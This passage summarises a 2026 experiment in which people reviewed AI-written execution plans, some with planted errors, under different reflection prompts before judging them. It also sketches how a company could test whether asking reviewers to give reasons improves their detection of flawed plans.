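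The closest experiment used writing tasks. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) showed 214 people an AI's plan and the resulting draft for each of five tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final judgment, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

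Participants who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, but the difference was significant only when compared with those who answered the what-if question, not with the control group. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds than the control group of judging the plans correctly. The results therefore give little support to either prompt.

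The results also provide little evidence about the effect of writing reasons. Participants could pick an assumption from a multiple-choice list, and every group, including the control group, had to write feedback on the plan, with a possible bonus for good feedback. If writing helps, it could have helped every group equally.

A company with many developers could run a more direct test. It could require reviewers to give reasons for approving or rejecting a randomly chosen half of the consequential plans, and mix in plans it already knows to be flawed or sound. If reviewers normally catch half of the flawed plans, detecting an improvement to 65% would take about 170 flawed plans in each group. Anthropic's test used more than six times that number of people.
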